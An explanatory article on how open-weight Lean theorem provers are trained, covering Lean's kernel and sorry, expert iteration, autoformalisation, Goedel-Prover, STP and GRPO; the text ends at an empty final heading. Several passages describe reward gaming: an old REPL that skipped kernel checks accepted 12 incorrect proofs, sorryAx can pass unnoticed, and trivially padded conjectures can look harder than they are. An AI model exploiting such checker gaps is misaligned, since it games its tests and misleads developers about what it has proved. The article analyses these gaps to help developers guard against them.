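# Reinforcement learning recipes of open-weight Lean theorem provers

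## What is a Lean prover, and what does the checker's verdict mean?

A Lean prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a programming language for stating theorems and checking their proofs by machine. Automatic checking lets developers train the model without human graders. The model writes many attempts at each theorem, Lean accepts some of them, and further training makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely. Since 2024, companies and university groups have released several of these models for anyone to download, including the DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover families. The method depends on how reliably acceptance indicates a correct proof, and Lean produces several signals that developers can mistake for a single verdict when building a training pipeline.

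### A theorem with and without its proof

In Lean, a theorem's statement is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof is a value of that type (Kripner and Straka, 2026, *NanoProof*). People rarely write this value by hand. They usually write tactics, which are commands that each carry out a proof step or search for one, and Lean builds the value from them. A small example is the theorem that if a natural number n is greater than zero, then so is n + n.

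```lean
theorem double_pos (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : 0 < n + n := by
  have step : n ≤ n + n := Nat.le_add_right n n
  exact Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le h step
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces n and the hypothesis h, and states the claim after the colon. The word `by` opens a tactic proof with one open goal, `0 < n + n`. The `have` line adds an intermediate statement and proves it with a lemma from Lean's library. The last line closes the goal by chaining 0 < n with n ≤ n + n. Lean prints nothing for this file. Longer proofs draw on Mathlib, the community library of formalised mathematics, which has more than 255,000 proofs by Kripner and Straka's count.

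The second version leaves the intermediate step unproved.

```lean
theorem double_pos' (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : 0 < n + n := by
  have step : n ≤ n + n := by
    sorry
  exact Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le h step
```

`sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. Lean prints the warning "declaration uses sorry" but no error. It then stores `double_pos'` with the other theorems, and later proofs can cite it. Lean would do the same if the theorem claimed that 2 = 5 and its whole proof were `sorry`. The placeholder also has legitimate uses. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) has a general-purpose model draft proofs as a series of `have` statements that each end in `sorry`, and a smaller prover then fills in the missing proofs.

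### From text to accepted theorem

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes a theorem and its proof. A parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then expands the notation, fills in whatever the user left implicit, runs the tactics, and produces the complete proof in Lean's much simpler core language. It also writes remarks, warnings and errors to a message log. The kernel, a small program, then checks whether the finished proof follows the rules of the core language and has the type that the theorem states. If the kernel accepts the proof, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its list of accepted declarations, and uses the updated environment to process the next command.

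Lean separates tactics from the kernel so that people can trust a proof without trusting the tactics that produced it. Tactics are large programs that anyone can write, and some have bugs. The kernel doesn't run tactics or search for proofs, so programmers can keep it small and reimplement it independently. The official version is in C++, and there are others in Rust and in Lean itself. When a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel normally rejects it, which keeps false theorems out.

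Lean's message log can therefore be free of errors even though the kernel has not accepted the core-language proof, and the kernel can accept that proof even when the log contains an error.

Lean's elaborator translates `sorry` into an appeal to an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The kernel checks proofs relative to the axioms in the environment, so it does not reject a proof for using `sorryAx`. Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, noted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of Lean's discussion forum, that people treat such a proof as unfinished only by convention. The elaborator can also insert `sorryAx` on its own, for instance to carry on after a failed step. Lean's documentation, in *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, leaves it to the calling code to make sure that an error is logged. In *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*, Hanson (2026) posted a theorem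 whose whole proof was `rfl` ("both sides are equal by definition"), but Lean recorded it as depending on `sorryAx`. A search of the proof text for "sorry" would have missed this. A command in the file, `#guard_msgs`, can also drop the warnings of the declaration that follows it.

Incorrect proofs have also passed without an error message because the kernel never checked them. Many pipelines run Lean through a REPL, a program that feeds it code and returns its messages. Kripner and Straka found that an older version of the Lean REPL, when it ran a proof one tactic at a time, never had the kernel check the pieces that the tactics produced. Their prover found 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F validation problems that this REPL accepted as complete. The example they print fails with an error when compiled as an ordinary file. An update in April 2025 added the missing check.

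A third piece of information helps with `sorry`, though not with a skipped kernel. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom on which the proof rests, directly or through other theorems. For `double_pos` the list is empty, and for `double_pos'` it contains `sorryAx`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, which Lean's *Axioms* states exactly:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
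- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has an element, one may take an element. Lean derives the law of excluded middle with its help.
- `Quot.sound`: when a relation links two elements, they become equal in the quotient by that relation, as 1 and 13 do on a clock face.

Any other axiom in the list should be checked. A user can declare any statement as an axiom, even a false one, and then use it to prove 2 = 5 without a warning. Some tactics also run a calculation in compiled code and accept the result without checking it. Lean records this as an axiom too, because the proof then depends on the whole compiler being correct.

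Even a proof that passes on all three counts shows only that the formal statement holds. Lean cannot check whether that statement says what its author meant, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. The same page distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit gaps in the system, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. A language model need not intend deception to produce a proof that exploits a gap, because training that rewards acceptance reinforces any proof the check accepts. For unreviewed AI-generated proofs, the page recommends a stricter tool than the everyday check in the editor.

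### How a language model writes a proof

Provers work in two main ways. In whole-proof generation, the model reads the theorem statement and writes the entire proof, which Lean checks once. In step-by-step generation, the model proposes one tactic, Lean runs it and returns the remaining goals, and the model proposes the next tactic. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren et al., 2024), whole-proof generation needs little communication between the model and Lean, but the model has to infer the intermediate goals without seeing them, and one wrong inference can invalidate every later line.

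Step-by-step provers usually embed the model in a tree search. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof, a small prover of this kind, samples six tactics for a state, runs them in Lean at once and discards the invalid ones. The model also estimates how much proof remains below each state, and the search uses this estimate to prioritize states. Suppose the theorem is that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. A tactic that splits both numbers into "zero" and "not zero" cases leaves four goals. Only one of the competing tactics has to succeed, but for this tactic to succeed, all four goals must be proved. NanoProof's search works on such goals separately, in whatever order looks promising.

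The two methods overlap. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 writes a whole proof, and if Lean finds an error, the system cuts the text at that point, adds the actual list of remaining goals as a comment and lets the model continue from there. A later prover, described in Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), submits a full proof, receives the compiler's messages and revises, repeating until the proof passes or the budget runs out. Most of the well-known open-weight systems still mainly write whole proofs. One practical reason, according to Kripner and Straka, is that whole-proof writing is ordinary text generation, so any strong language model can do it without adaptation, whereas tree search needs specially prepared data and a close link to Lean.

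### Attempts, benchmarks and pass@k

A prover that fails once may succeed on the next try, and a failed try wastes only computation. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of k sampled proofs. Suppose a test has four problems, the model writes eight proofs for each, and Lean accepts 8, 2, 1 and 0 of them. Three of the four problems have an accepted proof, so pass@8 is 75%. The expected pass@1 is the average of the four acceptance rates, 100%, 25%, 12.5% and 0%, which is about 34%.

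A problem's chance of counting as solved depends heavily on k. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a 27.5% chance of counting as solved at k = 32, and is almost certain to count at k = 1,024. More attempts also make it more likely that a false proof will pass the check. If one attempt in 10,000 passes because of a gap in the check, the problem has a 56% chance of being wrongly counted as solved over 8,192 attempts, a budget at which Ren and colleagues report results. Tree-search budgets are reported differently. Ren and colleagues list the budget of BFS-Prover, a step-by-step system, as 2048 × 2 × 600, which doesn't correspond exactly to any value of k.

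Three benchmarks recur in the literature:

- miniF2F has 488 school and competition problems, half for validation and half for testing, from sources such as the American contests AMC and AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- ProofNet has 185 validation and 186 test problems from undergraduate textbooks, in subjects such as analysis, abstract algebra and topology.
- PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, set between 1962 and 2023. In early 2025 the count stood at 658, so older results have a different denominator.

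The problem statements are also formalisations, and some were wrong. The Kimina team corrected several in miniF2F, and Ren and colleagues revised three more, so two papers that report miniF2F results may have tested slightly different theorems. Xin and colleagues also included the validation halves of miniF2F and ProofNet in their training data. By July 2026 miniF2F no longer distinguished between the best systems, since Leanstral 1.5 had solved every problem in both halves. Leanstral 1.5 also solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench.

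The provers also use different versions of Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran their tests on Lean 4.9, while *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) used Lean 4.15. Both versions are well behind the current one, so a model may have trained on a version with bugs that Lean's developers have since fixed.

### Open weights and the main systems

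"Open-weight" means that the developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run the model. The term doesn't cover the training data or the code that computed the reward, and Kripner and Straka complain that the stronger open-weight provers come without either. Developers differ in how much they release, though. Mistral AI released the weights of its first Leanstral with only a promise of a report on the training, whereas Leang and colleagues published their data with their models, and Kripner and Straka released everything needed to repeat their run. If the reward code is private, outsiders have to rely on the developers' description of what it checked.

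Nearly every prover starts from an existing language model, called the base model. In *Kimina-Prover Preview*, the Numina and Kimi teams (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. The hosting company Featherless lists the same base for the successor on its page *Kimina-Prover-72B*. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters. Some models activate only part of their weights for each word they process, and for two of these the table gives both the total and the active parameter counts. Expert iteration means repeatedly sampling proofs, keeping those the checker accepts, and fine-tuning on them. A cold start is a first round of fine-tuning on a small set of worked examples before reinforcement learning.

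| System | Date | Size | Base model | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover V1 | May 2024 | 7B | DeepSeekMath-Base | Expert iteration on machine-translated problems |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | 7B | DeepSeekMath-Base, with further pre-training on formal languages | Expert iteration, then reinforcement learning |
| Goedel-Prover | February 2025 | 7B | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | Expert iteration |
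| Kimina-Prover Preview | April 2025 | 72B | Qwen2.5-72B | Cold start, then reinforcement learning with long reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 671B and 7B | DeepSeek-V3-Base; DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base for the 7B | Expert iteration, cold start from subgoal proofs, reinforcement learning |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | July 2025 | 72B | Qwen2.5-72B | Large-scale reinforcement learning |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 8B and 32B | Qwen3 | Fine-tuning on synthetic problems and compiler feedback, reinforcement learning |
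| LongCat-Flash-Prover | March 2026 | 560B, about 27B active | LongCat Mid-train Base | Cold start, expert iteration, reinforcement learning with Lean as a tool |
| Pythagoras-Prover | June 2026 | 4B and 32B | Qwen | Fine-tuning from easy to hard, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on its own proofs |
| Leanstral 1.5 | July 2026 | 119B, about 6B active | Mistral Small 4 family | Further pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with compiler feedback |
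| NanoProof | October 2026 | 1B | None (trained from scratch) | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning with tree search |

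## How does expert iteration turn checked proofs into a better prover?

Expert iteration trains a prover on its own successes, so developers can start from theorems that have no proof yet. They need formal statements, which are much cheaper to write than formal proofs, and a great deal of computation. The loop has five steps:

1. Take a collection of formal statements and have the current model write several proofs of each.
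2. Run every attempt through Lean.
3. Keep accepted proofs, remove duplicates and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune a model on all the proofs collected so far, which makes it more likely to write such proofs for such statements.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new model, and stop when the gains become small.

The loop goes back to Polu and Sutskever's *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), which retrained a language model on its own checked proofs in Metamath, another proof language. Polu, Han and colleagues then used the loop in Lean in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022). In step 4 of each round, they fine-tuned the same base model afresh, as Goedel-Prover's developers later did. Only the collection of proofs therefore carries over from one round to the next.

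### In what sense this is reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to act in ways that earned reward. Here the action is a whole proof, and the reward r is 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers theorem x with proof y. The simplest reinforcement learning method, the policy gradient, averages the following quantity over the sampled proofs and moves the model's weights in that direction:

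r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. For an accepted proof, r is 1, and the step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on y. For a failed proof, r is 0, and the term disappears. Expert iteration is therefore close to a policy gradient with a pass/fail reward, except that developers take many fine-tuning steps on one large batch of samples before sampling again.

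This formula lowers the probability of failed proofs only indirectly. Probabilities add up to one, so making accepted proofs more likely makes everything else less likely, including correct proofs the model has not yet tried. Methods such as GRPO instead give failed proofs a negative weight.

Developers also decide how much weight each theorem gets in the training data. Suppose Lean accepts 14 of 16 attempts at one theorem and 1 of 16 at another. If the developers keep every accepted proof, the easy theorem supplies 14 times as many training examples as the hard one. Goedel-Prover's developers keep one proof per theorem, which gives both theorems the same weight.

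Step-by-step provers can make some use of failures, because they can use them to guide their search. Polu and Sutskever trained their model to predict whether the prover would prove a given goal, using goals it had failed to prove as negative examples. After two rounds, the share of validation theorems that their 700-million-parameter model proved rose from 42.6% to 43.2% when they trained it only on the new proofs, and to 47.2% when they added the predictions. So in that early experiment, most of this model's improvement came from a part of the method that whole-proof provers such as DeepSeek-Prover V1 and Goedel-Prover don't have.

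To check whether expert iteration solves more theorems only because it makes more attempts, Polu and colleagues ran the same searches without retraining the model. They generated 5,600 inequalities by combining known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to depths from 0 to 6. At depth 6, the searches without retraining proved none of the 800 statements, while expert iteration proved six. That is a small number, but the model had seen no proof at that depth and succeeded after training on its proofs of easier inequalities.

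### Where the statements come from

That result depended on a collection of easy, medium and hard problems. Mathlib contains mostly general lemmas and few competition-style exercises, so Polu and colleagues formalised 327 textbook and competition problems by hand. Their prover had solved 100 of them by the end, which they took as a sign that the set had too few problems of medium difficulty.

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) used a language model, instead of people, to translate ordinary mathematical problems into formal statements for expert iteration. Most later recipes depend on this translation, called autoformalisation. It can yield as many statements as there are problems on the internet, but some of them are faulty. A statement may be false, in which case attempts to prove it waste computation. It may be vacuous, with contradictory hypotheses from which any conclusion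 follows. Or it may be true but much easier than the original problem. Lean accepts proofs of vacuous and trivial statements, and these proofs enter the training data.

### DeepSeek-Prover V1

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 school, undergraduate and competition problems from the web, mostly in algebra and number theory. They fine-tuned their 7B base model on Mathlib statements paired with English descriptions written by GPT-4, then used it to translate the problems into Lean. After two filters, 712,073 statements remained.

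For the first filter, the model graded each statement on a five-level scale from "excellent" to "poor", and the team dropped statements with the lowest two grades. The grading prompt is an odd fit for school problems. Its criteria include relevance to current research and interdisciplinary potential, but not whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. Even so, with equal amounts of data, a model trained on proofs of high-graded statements solved 42.6% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@128, against 38.1% for one trained on proofs of low-graded statements.

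The second filter looks for vacuous statements. The model replaces the conclusion with `False` and tries to prove that. If it succeeds, the hypotheses contradict each other and the team drops the statement. One translation contained the hypothesis that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1. Reduced to this hypothesis, the check looks like this:

```lean
example (h : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1) : False := by
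  have bad := h 1
  norm_num at bad
```

The second line applies the hypothesis to z = 1, which gives 1² = −1, and `norm_num` shows that this is false. The filter catches only contradictions that the model can prove, so it misses subtler ones.

Another of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to repair a statement. In the original problem, a 3 × 3 matrix has a, b and c in its top row and determinant D, and the goal is to prove that D² = 154. The translation required the determinant to equal the same D for all nonzero a, b and c, which is impossible, and the model proved `False` from it. The paper proposes a corrected version in which the square of the determinant is 154 for all nonzero a, b and c. This version is false, because the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which equals 13 when a = b = c = 1, and 13² is 169. It would still pass the filter because its hypotheses are consistent.

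The team estimated that at least 20% of the statements, or more than 140,000, were incorrect even after filtering. They therefore had the model search for proofs of each statement and its negation at the same time, and stopped as soon as either search succeeded. They also added proofs of negations to the training data, so a wrong translation could still supply a valid example.

In the paper's notation, the negated version of a statement keeps the variables and hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. The search can therefore reject a claim such as "every positive x is negative", because no positive x is negative. The repaired determinant statement holds for some values of a, b and c and fails for others, so if the code follows the notation, neither version has a proof and both searches run until the budget is gone. If the hypotheses contradict each other, both versions have proofs and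 finding a proof doesn't show which version is right, so the `False` filter has to come first.

Neither check catches a translation that is true for a trivial reason. The paper's appendix includes a problem about two functions f and F built from binomial coefficients. In the Lean version, for every n ≥ 2 there is a k such that, if f(k) has a certain value, then there is an m for which F(m) having that value implies m = k. Choosing m = k proves this, whatever f and F are. Lean accepted a two-tactic proof, and the paper calls the translation "semantically faithful".

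After each round, the team fine-tuned the model on the new proofs and repeated the whole process, including translation. They ended with 8,066,621 proofs, which they describe as eight million statements with proofs. But only 712,073 statements passed filtering, so the total presumably includes several proofs of the same statement or new translations of the same problem.

The share of miniF2F test problems solved at pass@128 rose over four rounds from 34.0% to 39.3%, 41.4%, 45.1% and 46.3%. The share of validation problems solved rose more in the last round, from 54.5% to 59.4%. The team had used validation problems as examples in the grading prompt, which may have biased the selection of statements towards that half. The final model solved 50.0% of the test problems with 65,536 attempts per problem, and all runs together solved 52.0%. GPT-4 solved 23.0% with 64 attempts.

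Training on proofs of translated statements gave 42.6% on the test half, compared with 31.2% for training on Mathlib proofs alone. The translated set was 13 times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount. Increasing the amount alone brought diminishing returns, with eight million proofs adding two points over one million.

### Goedel-Prover

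In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop on more statements and released their code, models and data. They trained two translation models from the same 32B base. Formalizer A learned from pairs of ordinary and formal statements in Lean Workbook, a public collection of 140,000 machine-translated problems, mostly from a mathematics forum. Formalizer B learned from 170,000 translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that compiled in Lean.

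Each formalizer translated 928,000 problems eight times each, and every translation had to pass two tests. First, Lean had to compile it with `sorry` in place of a proof, which checks that the statement is well-formed but not that it matches the original problem. Then Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, compared it with the original problem four times, and at least two of the four verdicts had to be "Appropriate". On a single try, 46% of Formalizer A's translations and 76% of Formalizer B's passed both tests. These rates depend on Qwen's verdicts and don't measure how many translations were correct, and making eight tries per problem raises the chance that a wrong translation passes. For each problem, the team randomly picked one passing translation from each formalizer, which gave 1.64 million statements. Adding Lean Workbook brought the total to 1.78 million.

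The paper presents two problems as evidence that a statement's style affects the prover. For each, the prover succeeded on one formalizer's version and failed in all 16 attempts on the other's, although the paper calls all four versions reasonable. A simpler explanation is that both unproved versions are false.

- One says that if log₁₀ x is negative, then x lies between 0 and 1. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so x = −0.5 is a counterexample.
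- The other sets f(x) = 2^|x| + 3x² + ax + 1, assumes that f is even and concludes that a = 0. As printed, it uses the letter a in the formula before declaring it. Lean can compile this only by treating the first a as a separate variable, and then the theorem claims that an arbitrary real number is 0.

As the paper describes it, the loop attempts only proofs, never disproofs, so such a statement would use up 16 attempts every round.

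The team first used the reinforcement-trained version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to write 16 proofs of each statement. They kept one accepted proof per statement, chosen at random, and fine-tuned the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 base model on these proofs. The new prover wrote the next batch, and each later round started again from the same base model. The main Goedel-Prover model was itself trained without reinforcement learning, as the paper stresses, but the first proofs in the loop came from a model that was trained with it.

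The team added statements as they went, and the paper lists how many the provers had solved at each stage:

| Round | Translated statements | Solved so far | Lean Workbook solved (of 140,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 | 20,600 |
| 2 | 270,000 | 128,700 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 24,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 25,400 |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 27,800 |
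| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 28,800 |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 29,700 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 30,300 |

The two big jumps in solved statements, at rounds 4 and 7, came when the team added statements to the pool. The pool did not change between rounds 4 and 6, and two rounds of retraining and resampling added only 17,400 solved statements, about 4%. The Lean Workbook set stayed the same throughout, and the number of its statements solved rose by almost half over the whole run. Some of that rise would have happened without any training, because the prover made another 16 attempts at every statement in each round. The table has no sampling-only control, like the one Polu and colleagues ran, to show how much.

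The benchmark results are better evidence that the model improved. At pass@32 on miniF2F, Goedel-Prover solved 57.6%, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 48.2% before its reinforcement learning and 50.0% after. All three models were trained from the same base model, so the new training data most likely explains the gap. Using two formalizers helped a little, if at all. Provers trained on statements from only one formalizer scored 56.5% and 56.2%, and the reported margin of error on the main result is 0.7 points. Adding 104,000 Mathlib proofs raised the score on the undergraduate benchmark ProofNet from 13.3% to 15.6% but lowered the miniF2F score from 56.6% to 54.1%. Lin and colleagues kept the Mathlib proofs anyway, to broaden the model's range. They also tried preference training and reinforcement learning on the finished model, which added about three points at pass@32.

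Generating and checking proofs takes most of the computation in each round. One fine-tuning pass took about 12 hours on four H100 GPUs, or 48 GPU-hours. Generating 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements took 6 hours on 64 H100s, or 384 GPU-hours. Lean then took 10 hours on 8,000 CPUs to check the roughly 28 million proofs, or about ten CPU-seconds per proof. A stricter check that took twice as long would have made each round about a third longer.

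### Where the loop stalls

A theorem that the model never proves contributes nothing to its training. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 16 attempts produce a proof about 0.16% of the time. Without a proof, the model can get better at this theorem only by learning from proofs of other theorems, and there may be no useful ones if the collection lacks theorems of intermediate difficulty. Polu and colleagues contrasted this with self-play in games such as Go, where a program always has an opponent of its own strength. A prover has no obvious way to generate easier theorems that lead up to one that is too hard for it.

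In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the CPU time used in expert iteration. Their step-by-step prover tried to prove or disprove the roughly 82,000 statements in Lean-Workbook-Plus, a version of Lean Workbook. They first searched for at most 50 seconds per statement, then removed the settled statements, retrained the prover, and raised the limit in stages to an hour. The prover proved 13.1% of the statements and disproved 3.9%. The searches took 21,364 CPU-days, 98.5% of which went to statements that remained open. On average, they used about 34 CPU-minutes per settled statement and more than seven CPU-hours per open one.

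To reduce wasted compute, Wu and colleagues trained a second model, a critic, to estimate how close a proof state is to completion. They used it to rank the open statements and searched only the more promising half. The critic also guided the search within each problem, and the average length of the proofs found rose from 1.7 to 4.4 lines. Ranking reduces the compute the loop needs, but it also shifts search away from the hardest statements, which may include some of the most useful for training.

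Overfitting can also stall the loop. In Polu and Sutskever's experiments, a model that had overfitted its training theorems often did no worse on new ones, but using it to generate the next round's data badly hurt the loop. They suspected that an overconfident model explores less, so they stopped each round of training early.

Another response is to have the prover write its own problems. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a single model both to invent theorems and to prove them. The model reads a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and one lemma used in the proof, then writes a related but harder statement. It splits its proof attempts equally between these conjectures and the unproved statements of Lean Workbook. Accepted proofs train the prover as usual. For training in conjecturing, a conjecture is kept only if the prover succeeded in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter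 of them, and the proof used the given lemma. As the prover improves, it proves older conjectures too often for them to qualify, so the model has to produce harder ones.

It can also make conjectures that merely look harder. One that the appendix of *STP* (2025) prints as a sample takes positive a, b and c with a + b + c = 1, and claims among other things that

1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4.

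Every denominator is 1, so the inequality reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4. To discourage such padding, Dong and Ma divided the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of its statement and dropped the fifth of conjectures with the lowest ratios. In early runs, the conjectures had also drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorems included number theory. The final method gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the statements still unproved.

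Dong and Ma report that STP proved 28.5% of Lean Workbook, compared with Wu and colleagues' earlier best of 13.1%. The two teams used somewhat different versions of the collection and quite different provers, so the doubling isn't all due to the conjectures. In Dong and Ma's own runs, which are a fairer test, STP proved more of the same statements than either of two versions of plain expert iteration. Leaving the proofs of conjectures out of the final training lowered the miniF2F score at pass@128 from 61.2% to 58.3%, and the ProofNet score from 19.5% to 17.4%. The conjectures therefore helped, though most of the final model's score came from other things.

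Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, worked out when such a system can keep proving new theorems. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems only if every prover of a given kind succeeds on them at nearly the same rate. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to linked ones. Their main condition is that, for some fixed constant κ and every finite set A of theorems, κ times the number of links leading out of A is at least the total number of link-ends at theorems in A. No set of known theorems is then nearly cut off from the rest, and the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds. This is an assumption about how provers' success rates vary across theorems, and nobody has shown that it holds for Lean.

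Exponential growth also doesn't mean that the new theorems are interesting, since a system could achieve it with ever longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore suggest counting how many theorems lie within a few links of something the prover can already prove, and choosing conjectures that spread out through the network. *Seed-Prover* (2025) takes a more direct approach, in which a model writes easier variants of problems the prover can't solve in one pass and adds them to the training set.

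### What an accepted false proof does

The check is the loop's only safeguard against false proofs. If a gap in the check lets one through, step 3 keeps it and step 4 trains the next model to write more like it. Lean accepts those too, so proofs that exploit the gap become more common. Restarting from the base model each round doesn't prevent this, because the false proof is still in the collection.

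Hard and false statements are the most vulnerable to false proofs. An easy theorem has many genuine proofs to compete with a false one, but a false statement can pass only if a proof exploits a gap in the checking, so every proof the loop keeps for it is bad. At the end of Goedel-Prover's run, about 820,000 statements were still unsolved. If one attempt in a thousand had exploited a gap regardless of the theorem, a single round of 16 attempts per statement would have added about 13,000 false proofs, or about 1.4% of the number of genuine ones. Because the loop keeps one proof per statement, each false proof would have had the same weight as a genuine one.

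Proofs of vacuous or trivial statements do less damage, because they are valid Lean and may still teach useful tactics. But they reward a model for finding contradictions in the hypotheses instead of doing the mathematics. Developers who discover either kind of proof can delete it from the collection. If they restart from the base model each round, they can then train a prover without it. If they keep fine-tuning the same model, they also have to return to a version from before it trained on the bad proof.

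## How does reinforcement learning work when the only reward is pass or fail?

Expert iteration trains on accepted proofs and discards the failed ones. Many later recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning that also uses the failures, usually with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a model to solve mathematical problems in ordinary language. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 applied it to Lean the same year, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 kept it. GRPO compares several proofs of the same theorem, so it needs only a 1 or a 0 from Lean for each proof.

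### Scoring a group of proofs

The model samples a group of G proofs of one theorem, and each proof earns a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each proof:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage replaces r in the policy gradient, r · ∇ log π(y | x). The update makes a proof more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so there is no second model to train.

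With a pass/fail reward, the advantages depend only on the group size G and the number k of accepted proofs. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so each accepted proof has advantage √((G − k)/k) and each rejected proof has advantage −√(k/(G − k)). Suppose the model writes 32 proofs and Lean accepts 4. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so each accepted proof gets 0.875/0.331 ≈ 2.65 and each rejected proof gets −0.125/0.331 ≈ −0.38.

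| Accepted out of 32 | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof | Group's total update, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.57 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 31 | 0.18 | −5.57 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 0 | none rejected | 0 |

The last column uses a result from Bay and Yearick (2026). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that a group's total update equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average gradients of its accepted and rejected proofs. Suppose one theorem has a single success, another has an even split, and that difference is equally large for both. The theorem with a single success then moves the model about a third as much, although its one accepted proof gets more weight than any one proof in the evenly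 split group.

When Lean accepts all or none of the proofs in a group, every reward equals the group's mean, so the model learns nothing from that group. This happens often with hard theorems.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every part of the proof. If a proof has twenty sound lines and one faulty one, GRPO makes all twenty-one less likely in that context. The model can learn which lines were sound only because the sound lines also appear in accepted proofs.

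### Limits on each update

GRPO restrains the update in two ways. The first is clipping. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the trainer divides its current probability by its probability when the model wrote the proof. Call this ratio ρ. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token in an accepted proof earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a rejected proof earns nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping matters only if the trainer updates the model several times on the same proofs. The DeepSeekMath team made one update per batch, at which point every ratio is still 1.

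The other restraint is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that reinforcement learning started from. If q is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, the penalty is q − log q − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty is multiplied by a coefficient, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.02 for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

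*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised two of GRPO's divisions. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a theorem's weight depend on its difficulty. Dividing each output's total by its length also introduces a bias, because it spreads the penalty for a long failure over more tokens. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. Without the standard deviation, a lone success among 32 outputs has an advantage of 0.97, about twice the 0.5 that each success gets in an even split. With it, the ratio is more than five.

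Penalising failures may work better than training only on successes. DeepSeekMath compared GRPO with a close relative of expert iteration that also samples from the current model but trains only on correct answers. GRPO did better on two sets of ordinary mathematics problems. This doesn't settle the matter for Lean, because a trained model supplied graded rewards in the GRPO runs, so the gain may have come partly from the finer scores.

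### A lone success on a hard theorem

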